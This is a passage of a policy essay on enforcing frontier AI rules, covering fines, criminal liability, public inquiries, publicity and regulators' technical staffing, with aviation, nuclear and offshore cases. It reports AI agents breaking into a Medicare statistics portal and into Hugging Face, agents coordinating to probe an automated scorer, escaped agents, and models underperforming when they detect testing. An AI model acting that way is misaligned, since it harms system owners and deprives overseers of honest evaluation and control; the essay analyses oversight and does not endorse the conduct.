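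A fine of a few dollars for parents differs greatly from a fine of millions for a company with a legal department. Still, a developer's staff might also find it easier to object to breaking the law than to spending money the company has already budgeted for fines. A regulator can reduce the risk that companies treat fines as a routine expense by raising the penalty for repeated breaches, as New York does, and by ordering the company to correct the fault as well as pay.

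The complaint that companies pass fines on to their customers applies more to daily penalties than to single fines. A developer that could earn more by raising its prices would probably have done so before it was fined, so shareholders bear most of the cost of a single fine. A daily penalty that the company expects to pay for as long as it sells the product is more like a tax, and customers may pay part of it, especially if they have no good alternative. Even then, the higher price makes the unlawful product less attractive relative to lawful rivals.

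### Personal and criminal liability

Shareholders pay a company's fine, but managers decide whether to run a test. A manager whose bonus depends on an early release may accept a risk that is bad for the company. Legislatures can address this by penalizing individuals with fines that the company may not reimburse, bans from the industry or prison sentences. Such penalties would also affect managers of a company too poor to pay for the harm it might cause.

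In Britain, disobeying a workplace prohibition notice can lead to up to two years in prison. In Cyprus, draft legislation would punish obstructing an official who is enforcing the AI Act with up to six months in prison, a fine of up to €10,000 or both, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Violators of proposed AI laws could face fines of €35 million* (2026). In the United States, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the government seek civil or criminal penalties against companies that do not comply.

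Two American cases show how unevenly this works. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. More than five years later, a jury convicted Don Blankenship, the chief executive of the mine's owner, of conspiring to break safety rules. He received a year in prison, the maximum for that offence, and a $250,000 fine. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Prosecutors tried only one person, Mark Forkner, the aircraft's former chief technical pilot, whom they accused of misleading the FAA about MCAS. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

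Responsibility may be even harder to assign at an AI developer. Hundreds of people contribute to a model, and perhaps none of them knows everything that made it dangerous. A prosecutor might find it easiest to charge the person who signed the safety report, which would make that job hard to fill. The prosecutor would also have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, even though experts disagree on the technical matters involved.

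The most serious objection is that fear of prosecution would make engineers less honest. A regulator learns about most faults from the people who build the model. If engineers' written concerns about a result can be used as evidence against them, they will write down fewer concerns. For this reason, aviation regulators in many countries protect pilots and mechanics who report their own mistakes, though the protection usually doesn't cover deliberate violations.

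That exception is a good guide for AI. Criminal liability should apply to lying to the regulator, destroying logs and knowingly defying a stop order. In each case the offender knows what he is doing, and the prosecutor doesn't have to show that a model was dangerous. An error of judgement about a model's risks should not be a crime. A law could also require a named executive to certify each safety report personally, as US law has required for company accounts since 2002. The executive would face a criminal penalty only for a certificate he knew to be false. He would then have a strong reason to ask, before the release, whether someone had tested the final version.

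## Public inquiries and published findings

A public inquiry takes evidence, works out what went wrong and publishes its findings, usually with recommendations. It usually has no power to punish anyone, partly so that engineers who fear prosecution will talk to it. Nobody has to follow its recommendations, whereas stop orders and fines are binding. An inquiry is still useful because a regulator can't correct a fault that nobody understands, and may not want to look for one that it helped to cause.

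### Four kinds of inquiry

In Britain, a minister can set up an inquiry into a particular event under the *Inquiries Act 2005*. The United States has a permanent body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), that investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents. A parliament can assign an inquiry to a committee of its members. A regulator can also publish the results of its own investigation, as the FTC did in January 2025 after ordering five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to answer questions about cloud companies' investments in AI developers.

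| Form | Power to compel evidence | Independence | Publication | What follows from its recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory inquiry (UK) | Chair can demand documents and testimony; ignoring a demand is a crime | Panel must be impartial, but a minister appoints it | Minister must publish the report, but can hold back harmful material | The Act requires no response |
| Accident investigator (NTSB) | Subpoenas, which courts enforce | Separate from the transport department and the aviation regulator | Must publish its findings | Transportation Secretary must answer in writing within 90 days |
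| Parliamentary committee (Australia) | Can summon people in the country, but has little hold over those abroad | Independent of ministers, but members belong to parties | Reports to parliament; can hear evidence in private | Government usually replies, sometimes very late |
| Regulator's own investigation (FTC study) | Can order companies to answer | Separate from the companies, but a poor judge of its own mistakes | May publish, without trade secrets | Regulator can act on the findings itself |

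Inquiries seldom need to compel people to give evidence. Past inquiries got the vast majority of what they wanted by asking informally, according to the *Inquiries Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005). A formal demand can still help a willing witness, because a former employer can't easily sue someone for an answer the law required. This protection could matter in AI, where former employees told a House of Commons committee in 2026 about contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

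British ministers sometimes set up inquiries without using the Act. These inquiries can't take evidence on oath or order anyone to produce documents, and Local Government Lawyer's *Ministers attacked for setting up public inquiries with inadequate powers* quotes a parliamentary committee's complaint that the public has less confidence in them. In November 2026, members of the US House of Representatives founded the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents, Lau and colleagues report. As an informal group, it can't issue subpoenas either, unlike the committees that Democrats will control from January.

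A statutory inquiry's independence has limits too. The minister sets its terms of reference and can suspend it or restrict public access, which would be awkward if the inquiry had to examine the government's own computer security. The NTSB is better placed to criticise officials. The FAA had approved the 737 MAX partly on the basis of assumptions about how pilots respond to several alarms at once. In September 2019, while the aircraft was grounded, the NTSB urged the FAA to re-examine those assumptions.

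Governments can easily ignore a parliamentary report. In Britain, the government is expected to reply within about two months, as Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) note in *AI & Human Rights* when discussing another committee's report on AI. Australia's Senate published a report on AI in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response about sixteen months later, on 1 April 2026. The arrangement for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is better because the Secretary of Transportation must give public reasons for rejecting a recommendation.

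### Keeping investigation apart from blame

Under section 2 of Britain's *Inquiries Act 2005*, an inquiry panel has no power to rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, but it must not hold back from establishing facts that make someone's liability obvious. In the United States, the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

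Suppose a Larkfield engineer tells an investigator that she skipped a test because the release was due on Friday. Her answer explains the accident, but it may also give lawyers suing Larkfield the evidence they need. If they can't show the investigator's report to a jury, Larkfield has less reason to tell her to say nothing. The protection is only partial, because a lawyer can still question her separately.

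Critics worry that this arrangement shields the company. The NTSB lets manufacturers take part in an investigation because it needs their engineers, and it routinely asks them to comment on the final report. *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, a column from the pilots' association AOPA, points out that pilots and bereaved families rarely get the same access. A body investigating AI incidents would have the same difficulty, since it could hardly interpret a model's logs without the developer's help.

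CSH Law's *What information from an NTSB report is admissible evidence in court* explains that courts exclude the National Transportation Safety Board's opinion on the probable cause of an accident but may admit the factual portions of its report. This may make families' cases take longer, but they can still bring them, because injured people can demand documents from the company and hire their own experts. Regulators and prosecutors can also run separate investigations.

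Britain faced a harder version of this problem after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. Witnesses from companies that had worked on the building threatened to stay silent in case prosecutors used their answers. In 2020 the Attorney General promised that nothing a witness told the inquiry would be used to prosecute that witness. The witnesses then testified, and the police kept investigating. But the police wanted to study the inquiry's final report, which didn't appear until September 2024, before finishing their case.

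Australia's parliamentary committee on AI has proposed barring regulators from basing a penalty on information in the incident reports that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still investigate independently and impose a penalty. This seems fair, provided that they can use their own powers to demand any logs included in a report. Otherwise a developer could keep its most damaging evidence out of any penalty case by putting it in the report.

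### The Australian inquiry into OpenAI's Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. The portal belonged to Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what happened next through almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

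OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia about it on 10 September, using an address for tip-offs from the public. It wrote that the model had read parts of the server's program files and created a small test file, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. On 15 September the agency confirmed the weakness, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

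The public therefore went 97 days without knowing about the breach. For about 54 of those days, OpenAI had apparently not noticed it. For at least 29, OpenAI knew but had not told the Australian government, and for the last 14 the government knew too. A legal reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29 days, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. The 54 days were a failure of monitoring, which a different rule would have to address.

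The documents also show why someone other than the government should investigate. On 18 September the agency's security chief texted that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Officials may have had good reason for this, since they were still checking the system, but they also had an interest in controlling the news.

Parliament had already set up a suitable committee, though for other reasons. It created the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, five weeks before the public heard of the breach (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). The committee had to cover thirteen subjects, including copyright and jobs, by 30 November.

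The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the inquiry's hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, went instead and apologised. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had waited to share information because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to give even partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

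Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm if one uses the internet improperly. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he said this had let the company report a later breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government systems. Both companies supported mandatory reporting. The hearing put these statements on the public record, which is useful if they prove false, but gave the committee no way to check them.

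Australian committees can take evidence in private, but neither Information Age nor KBC mentions any such evidence from the October hearing. The government was more secretive about its own review. It ordered its departments and agencies to carry out a "rapid review" of the breach, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations without releasing the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting with a time limit, and another concerns options for an offence of failing to prevent harm. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell which failures led to these recommendations.

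Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that on 12 October, six days after the hearing, the committee advised Albanese to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, was published by 24 November and makes 46 recommendations, including independent audits, clear deadlines for incident reports and evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. By then the government had announced mandatory requirements for frontier developers and a new AI safety regulator, and it plans legislation for 2027.

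It is hard to know how much of this the inquiry caused, because the government was already preparing AI legislation before the breach, and the breach itself put pressure on ministers. But the inquiry got a senior executive to explain the delay in public within two weeks of its disclosure. The 2024 Senate committee, which had no breach to ask about, had less success with the technology companies. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reports that the committee complained of their "disappointing avoidance" of its questions.

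### The August reports on Hugging Face

Outside experts can also investigate without legal power if the company cooperates. On 26 August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, published their own investigation the same day.

These reports changed the public account of the attack. In Perez's summary, the attack was first described as a single system straying while pursuing its goal in a test, but the investigators found that the agents had worked together, exchanging more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up themselves. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. A developer would need to know that to prevent a repeat, because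 securing the answers would not remove the agents' interest in the scorer.

The reports appeared about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role, far sooner than most official inquiries finish. But OpenAI could decide whether to let outsiders investigate and what they would examine. A company can also allow a voluntary investigation that explains one incident thoroughly while it keeps quiet about the next. By 26 August, OpenAI's security team had had the Medicare breach on record for at least two weeks, and the public would not learn of it for another four weeks.

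METR and Redwood examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. A statutory inquiry could also demand the emails in which managers approved a test with reduced safeguards, and question those managers. It could ask Hugging Face for evidence that OpenAI doesn't hold. It might be best for the same technical experts to work for an investigator with these powers, so that the next company couldn't refuse them access.

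### Whether publicity deters

Publishing a company's failings can be a sanction in itself. In 2009 OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, began issuing a press release when its penalties in a case reached $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses this cutoff much like an experiment. A factory that owes $41,000 has probably behaved about as badly as one that owes $39,000, but OSHA was much more likely to publicise the first. The paper examines how well other nearby workplaces in the same industry did in later inspections.

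*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that when OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, issued a press release about a factory's penalty, other workplaces within about three miles had 73 percent fewer violations and also fewer injuries. A typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 percent, so the publicity seems to have had about one and a half times the effect of an inspection. The paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

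This is strong evidence that publicity adds to deterrence, because the penalties on either side of the cutoff were nearly the same. It doesn't prove that publicity would work without penalties, since every press release announced a penalty. Workplaces also improved only where unions were strong, probably because workers there could use the bad news to demand changes. In *Name and Shame*, Baker found no consistent effect when the US government published lists of the colleges whose prices had risen most.

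The figure of 210 would not apply to frontier AI, because it is so large only when one local story can reach a great many workplaces. If Larkfield had five rivals and each responded as strongly as the nearest workplaces did, a press release would have the same effect as only seven or eight inspections. Few AI researchers belong to unions, but they are hard to replace and can find other jobs. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement calling for the ability to slow AI development. A finding that their employer had hidden an incident might worry them more than it would worry customers.

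### When an inquiry is worth its cost

Orders and fines work best when a regulator knows which company broke which rule. For a single missed test at Larkfield, an inquiry would be a waste of time. An inquiry adds most when several organisations contributed to a failure, or when nobody broke a rule but perhaps there should have been one. Both were true of the Medicare breach. Fining OpenAI would not have made Services Australia check its inbox sooner, and OpenAI had no specific duty in Australia to report AI incidents.

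Inquiries can be slow. The one into Bloody Sunday, when British soldiers shot civilians in Northern Ireland in 1972, took 12 years and cost £192 million, according to Local Government Lawyer. In AI, findings even two years old might describe a model that nobody uses any more. But the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill reported in less than eight months, without subpoena power. A legislature could set a similar time limit for an AI inquiry and require urgent recommendations within weeks, as the Australian committee did voluntarily.

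A public report can also teach attackers how to repeat an attack. Section 19 of the British Act deals with this by allowing restrictions on what an inquiry publishes. For an AI incident, the panel could withhold a working method of breaking into a system until everyone exposed had fixed the weakness, but still publish the dates, the missed warnings and the managers' decisions. The Australian government's refusal to release any findings is much harder to justify, because Services Australia had taken the portal offline eight weeks earlier. Someone independent of both the company and the government should check each deletion, because either could cite security to hide an embarrassing mistake.

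Even a fast inquiry usually starts weeks after the incident, and by then the developer may have deleted logs or changed the model. As soon as the regulator learns of a serious incident, it should therefore order the developer to preserve both, before anyone has decided whether to hold an inquiry.

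## How much technical expertise the regulator needs

Preserved logs are useful only to someone who can interpret them. A regulator can employ such an expert, pay an outside one when needed, or require the developer to explain the logs and prove that the explanation is right. The best mix depends on the decision. Establishing that a report is late takes no technical expertise, but even the engineers who built a model may disagree about whether it is safe to return to service.

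### What officials must know for each decision

Fining a developer for a missing report takes almost no technical knowledge. Officials need to know what report the law required, when it was due and whether it arrived. When the AI Office wrote to companies that had published no summary of their training data, its staff didn't have to understand how the models worked.

A regulator needs people who can find the weakness in a test in order to judge a safety plan. Suppose Larkfield reports that its model failed in all 100 attempts to break into a practice network. If the model's true success rate were 3 percent, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of failing all 100 times, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The test therefore can't rule out a rate of nearly 3 percent, and at that rate an attacker who tried 1,000 times would succeed about 30 times.

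A statistician could work that out, but it takes more experience to ask how hard Larkfield tried to get the model to succeed. The model may have failed because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or because it detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability. Outsiders can do much of this work, as long as someone at the regulator can tell a thorough review from a superficial one.

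An official who specifies a correction has to describe a result that the developer can't fake and choose a test for it, but doesn't need to know how to retrain a model. A compliance order usually allows weeks, so the regulator has time to bring in a consultant, though it still has to defend the order in court.

Halting a model on uncertain evidence depends more on speed. Someone has to read an alarming result at short notice and tell the head of the agency what it does and doesn't prove. A contractor may need a week just to sign a confidentiality agreement, so these experts should be on staff, or at least under contract with their access already arranged. The law should also require officials to consult them. The Commerce Department had its own testing centre when it forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, but outsiders still don't know whether anyone there examined the evidence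 first.

Approving a halted model's return to service probably takes the most knowledge. The developer has designed its repair around the known fault, and officials have to consider whether the same fault could reappear in a form nobody has tested. But the regulator usually has more time for this decision, so it can get a second opinion. It should ask someone other than the people who recommended the halt, since they may be reluctant to admit that the danger was small.

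Britain's nuclear regulator expects power companies to be "intelligent customers" of their contractors, knowing enough to specify the work and judge the result. An AI regulator needs at least that much in-house expertise for every enforcement action except the simplest fines.

### The case for experts on the staff

A developer chooses which tests to run and how to describe them. An official who has never tested a model must rely almost entirely on the developer's account. In November 2026 three campaign groups complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The groups want the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much computing power a provider used and what its evaluations found.

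Hiring outside experts only partly solves the problem, because many of them depend on developers. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research test frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements with the companies. Evaluators report that access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks. An evaluator who embarrasses a developer might have to wait longer for the next model. Qualified independent evaluators are also scarce, and Christoph considers the pool even thinner than the AI Office's own unit.

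A regulator has no time to build a technical team during an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of Mythos's hacking skills within six days of Anthropic announcing the model, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. AISI, a government body, could start at once because it has its own researchers. But it also needed Anthropic's goodwill, because no British law gives it a right to test anything. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the EU's AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to the same model. Farrell, the analyst whose work the newsletter summarised, recommends combining British technical expertise with the EU's legal powers.

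### What happened when Boeing certified its own aircraft

The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX is the strongest evidence that regulators need in-house experts. The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' employees to check some designs on its behalf. It used to appoint these engineers individually, but in 2009 it let Boeing choose them, and they began reporting to Boeing's managers. By the time of the MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had roughly 40 staff.

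The FAA delegated more of the work as the project went on. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by late 2016 the agency had delegated about nine in ten of the plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules.

Boeing meanwhile changed MCAS, the program that later pushed both aircraft into their fatal dives. In the original design, it worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. According to the inspector general, some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. Those engineers therefore couldn't apply their expertise to the more powerful version.

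Boeing's own engineers did not make up for the FAA's limited expertise. A House committee reported in 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew this, and none of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had seen undue pressure.

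A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that a regulator can delegate checks without compromising safety if it stays involved. In this case, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Another committee, appointed by the Transportation Secretary, went further and defended the delegation system as effective. Nobody has suggested that 40 officials could have repeated the work of 1,500 engineers, but they needed to know which parts were new or had changed and check those themselves.

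Larkfield trained its model for five more weeks after the test, much as Boeing strengthened MCAS after describing it to the FAA. A developer should have to report such a change directly to the regulator's engineers, who should decide whether the earlier test is still valid.

In-house experts also help only if their managers listen to them. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their specialists on two other Boeing safety questions after the company objected. In 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio by the end of the year, because they suspected cracks in the reactor's lid. The NRC never issued the order and let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel, leaving a thin lining to hold back the reactor's pressure. The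 NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had wanted to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

A manager may have good reason to disagree with an engineer, but should have to do so in writing. Congress protected technical judgement differently in December 2020, when it required the FAA to approve each employee Boeing chose to do certification work on the agency's behalf. It also made it unlawful for Boeing's supervisors to interfere with those employees.

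### Duties of care and safety cases

The argument for a regulator staffed mainly by lawyers and supervisors is that the developer should do the technical work. The duty of care that US senators have discussed would let the company choose its precautions. A requirement to make a safety case is more specific, because the company must give a documented argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe before going ahead with it.

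Under an ordinary rule, the regulator has to show that Larkfield broke it. If Larkfield has to submit a safety case instead, the regulator only has to find a gap that Larkfield can't fill. This is much easier, because noticing that an argument is incomplete takes less knowledge than completing it. For example, if the model behaved strangely in one test and Larkfield's engineers can't say why, officials can reject the case without explaining the behavior themselves.

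British workplace law shifts the burden of proof in a similar way. Employers must keep people safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". If prosecutors accuse a company of failing in that duty, the company must prove it could not reasonably have done more.

Another reason to keep the technical staff small is that the regulator can hire outside experts when it needs them. Schwab and colleagues report that METR already has a contract to help the AI Office develop ways of assessing loss-of-control risk. Detailed testing rules also go out of date quickly, and so does the knowledge of the people who wrote them. An engineer who left a developer three years ago may never have worked with the kind of agent that attacked Hugging Face.

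A general duty of care needs skilled people to apply it. Schwab and colleagues found 21 provisions on safety testing in the countries they studied, and in most cases the laws and guidelines that call for tests don't define a passing result. An official then has to decide what counts as passing, and explain to the developer why, for example, 100 failed attacks are not enough. A duty of care takes less expertise to write than a detailed rule, but the regulator needs that expertise later, for every model.

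### British safety regulators employ specialists too

Britain has tried this kind of regulation for fifty years, so its experience is a fair test of whether a regulator that sets goals can do without experts. In July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. A government inspector had visited the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the inspections so superficial that they were of little use in assessing how the company managed safety.

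Cullen recommended replacing many detailed rules with safety cases, and moving responsibility from the energy ministry to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace-safety regulator. An operator in British waters now can't run an installation until the regulator accepts its safety case. The regulator still needs technical expertise under this system. It employs specialists in fields such as well control, structures, and fire and explosion, who read the safety cases and then go offshore to check whether companies follow them. Companies must also have an independent expert verify the equipment that safety depends on.

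The Office for Nuclear Regulation likewise sets broad goals for Britain's nuclear industry and has its own specialists judge whether companies meet them. In both industries the law lets the company choose its methods, and the regulator keeps enough experts to reject a bad choice.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows what can happen to a safety case without such a reader. In 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had written its safety case but left more than 40 percent of the hazards "open", meaning that nobody had finished dealing with them. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not stop the air force from accepting the case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that people had treated the work as a formality because everyone assumed the Nimrod was safe after some thirty years of safe flying.

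No independent regulator had assessed that safety case, and the government created a regulator for military aircraft after the review. A frontier developer could easily make the same mistake. After selling four models without a catastrophe, it might treat the safety case for the fifth as a matter of collecting documents. An outside reader with a good technical education and no stake in the release date would be more likely to notice holes in the argument.

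With safety cases, the regulator still needs experts, but their job is to check evidence rather than produce it. It may need fewer of them, because checking takes less work.

### Who chooses the experts, who pays them and who can act

Several arrangements place experts between the regulator and the developer. The most prominent, the EU's scientific panel, has 60 members, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that a simple majority of the panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a concrete risk across the EU. Only the Commission can act on an alert. A third of the panel's members can ask the AI Office to demand information from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse.

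The law requires panel members to be independent of AI providers, and the European Commission says most work at universities. Independence is hard to achieve in such a small field. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, whose evaluations depend on access that developers grant voluntarily. Excluding everyone in that position would leave the panel without many of the people who know how to test frontier models, so it is probably better to publish members' interests, as the Commission does.

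According to the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), panel members receive fees for acting as rapporteurs or contributors on tasks that the AI Office has requested. An expert who spends a month preparing an alert on the panel's own initiative is therefore apparently unpaid. Alerts matter most when the AI Office has overlooked a danger, and in that case it won't have requested the work. The Commission should pay for any alert that the panel agrees to investigate.

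The panel has already been useful. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. But the panel first met in person on 23 November and was still deciding the scope of its initial work on evaluations and on most of the main risks, so it could hardly have advised on a stop order that week.

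California has begun to organise private experts by enacting a law on registering AI auditors on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, an analysis of an earlier version, the bill covered audits that a state statute requires an independent auditor to carry out. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires no such audit. If that definition survived, registration will have little effect on frontier models until the legislature requires audits of them.

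The governor signed a second law the same day, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI models and sets requirements for their expertise and methods. Senator McNerney's office, which wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. Careful developers can use it to show that their models are safe, but it does not require audits of the careless developers that most need them.

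Illinois addressed that problem in SB 315, which requires large developers to be audited. A compulsory audit is a clear improvement if the auditor is competent and free to report bad news, but an auditor may not be free to do so if its client can replace it the next year.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to report their pollution, and the auditors often wrote down readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment with the state regulator, Esther Duflo and three other economists changed the system for about half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it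 isn't clear how much of the effect came from the choice of auditor and how much from the rechecks.

A regulator can recheck smoke from a chimney much more easily than a model's tendency to deceive its testers. It will therefore catch fewer dishonest reports in AI, so the choice of auditor matters more. British financial regulators have a good solution. They can order a bank to pay for a report by a "skilled person", whom the regulator appoints or approves so that the bank can't simply choose someone friendly to it.

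| Arrangement | Who chooses the expert | Who pays | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Commission | Commission, for tasks the AI Office requests | Commission |
| Outside evaluators under Article 92 | Commission | Commission | Commission |
| California's verification organisations | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Presumably the developer | Nobody has to |
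| FRONTIER Act assessors (bill) | Developer, from a licensed group | Developer | Commerce Department, mainly in an emergency |
| British skilled-person reports | Financial regulator appoints or approves | Bank | Financial regulator |
| Inspectors based at US nuclear plants | NRC | Mostly plant owners, through fees | NRC |

An evaluator can also work inside the company, as Australia's parliamentary committee on AI has recommended. They would see test results before anyone had edited them for a report, and would hear about problems informally from staff. The NRC keeps at least two inspectors at each operating nuclear plant for much the same reason. It reassigns them after at most seven years, because people who work with a company's staff every day come to share the company's view.

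An evaluator based at a company can still miss important things. In 2012 the US bank JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office. Its main regulator had about 65 examiners based at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the relevant figures out of its regular reports, and that the examiners learned from the press how serious the problem was. An AI evaluator would need to know where to look, and to have the right to search internal records without asking for each one.

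The law should also let evaluators report a serious danger to the regulator immediately, without the developer's permission, and should bar the developer from ending their access in response. Otherwise, a developer that hosts evaluators voluntarily can end their access when it chooses, and it may have made them promise confidentiality.

### Testing bodies that cannot give orders

Many governments have built technical expertise without connecting it to any legal power. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. Eleven have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. Britain's AISI, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit but can't compel a company to change one.

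The duties on companies are just as weak. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation that the researchers found, only six are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the AI Act and one in Korea's AI Basic Act, require the company that built the model to test it. Ninety of the 136 mention self-assessment, while thirty allow for an independent third party. A sentence in a strategy document counts the same as an article of a statute in these figures, so they are a better measure of what governments write than of how much testing goes on.

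The finding about the eleven bodies concerns only whether the same organisation both tests and enforces. Korea's AI safety institute can't give orders, but the science ministry can order a company to correct a violation, and nothing prevents the ministry from using the institute's results. Separating the two roles also has an advantage, since a developer may show more to a tester that can't fine it.

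Serious findings need to reach somebody with the power to act. A government that prefers to keep its testers separate from the regulator could require the testers to send any such finding to the regulator within a day, and require the regulator to say within a week what it will do. Britain cannot currently do this because it has no regulator with power over frontier models.

### How many people it takes

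The AI Office's safety unit had a few dozen people, though the reported figures differ slightly. At the end of July 2026, days before the office gained its powers, The Next Web reported that the unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people. A Commission official told Soares that the safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34, out of 145 staff in all. An earlier answer to the European Parliament had put the safety unit at more than 40. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, adds that most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

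Many think this is too few. Five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than four times the 36 evaluators, or a little over twice the present number if the 160 includes the compliance team.

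AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people. These posts still depend on the EU's 2027 budget, according to Soares, and they may not go to the unit that tests frontier models. A Council of the EU paper says the Commission needs 53 more full-time staff for its new role overseeing AI systems, such as chatbots that a company builds on its own model. Fifteen of the 53 would apparently come from elsewhere in the Commission, leaving 38, the same number AP reported.

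Older regulators are much larger. The NRC had about 2,800 staff in 2024 and oversaw 94 power reactors, and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has roughly 700 staff. Their inspectors also deal with waste, security and many buildings, so an AI regulator would need fewer staff. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing is a closer match. It had about as many people as the AI Office's evaluation unit and was responsible for one company. The official reviews found that it lacked the people and experience it needed.

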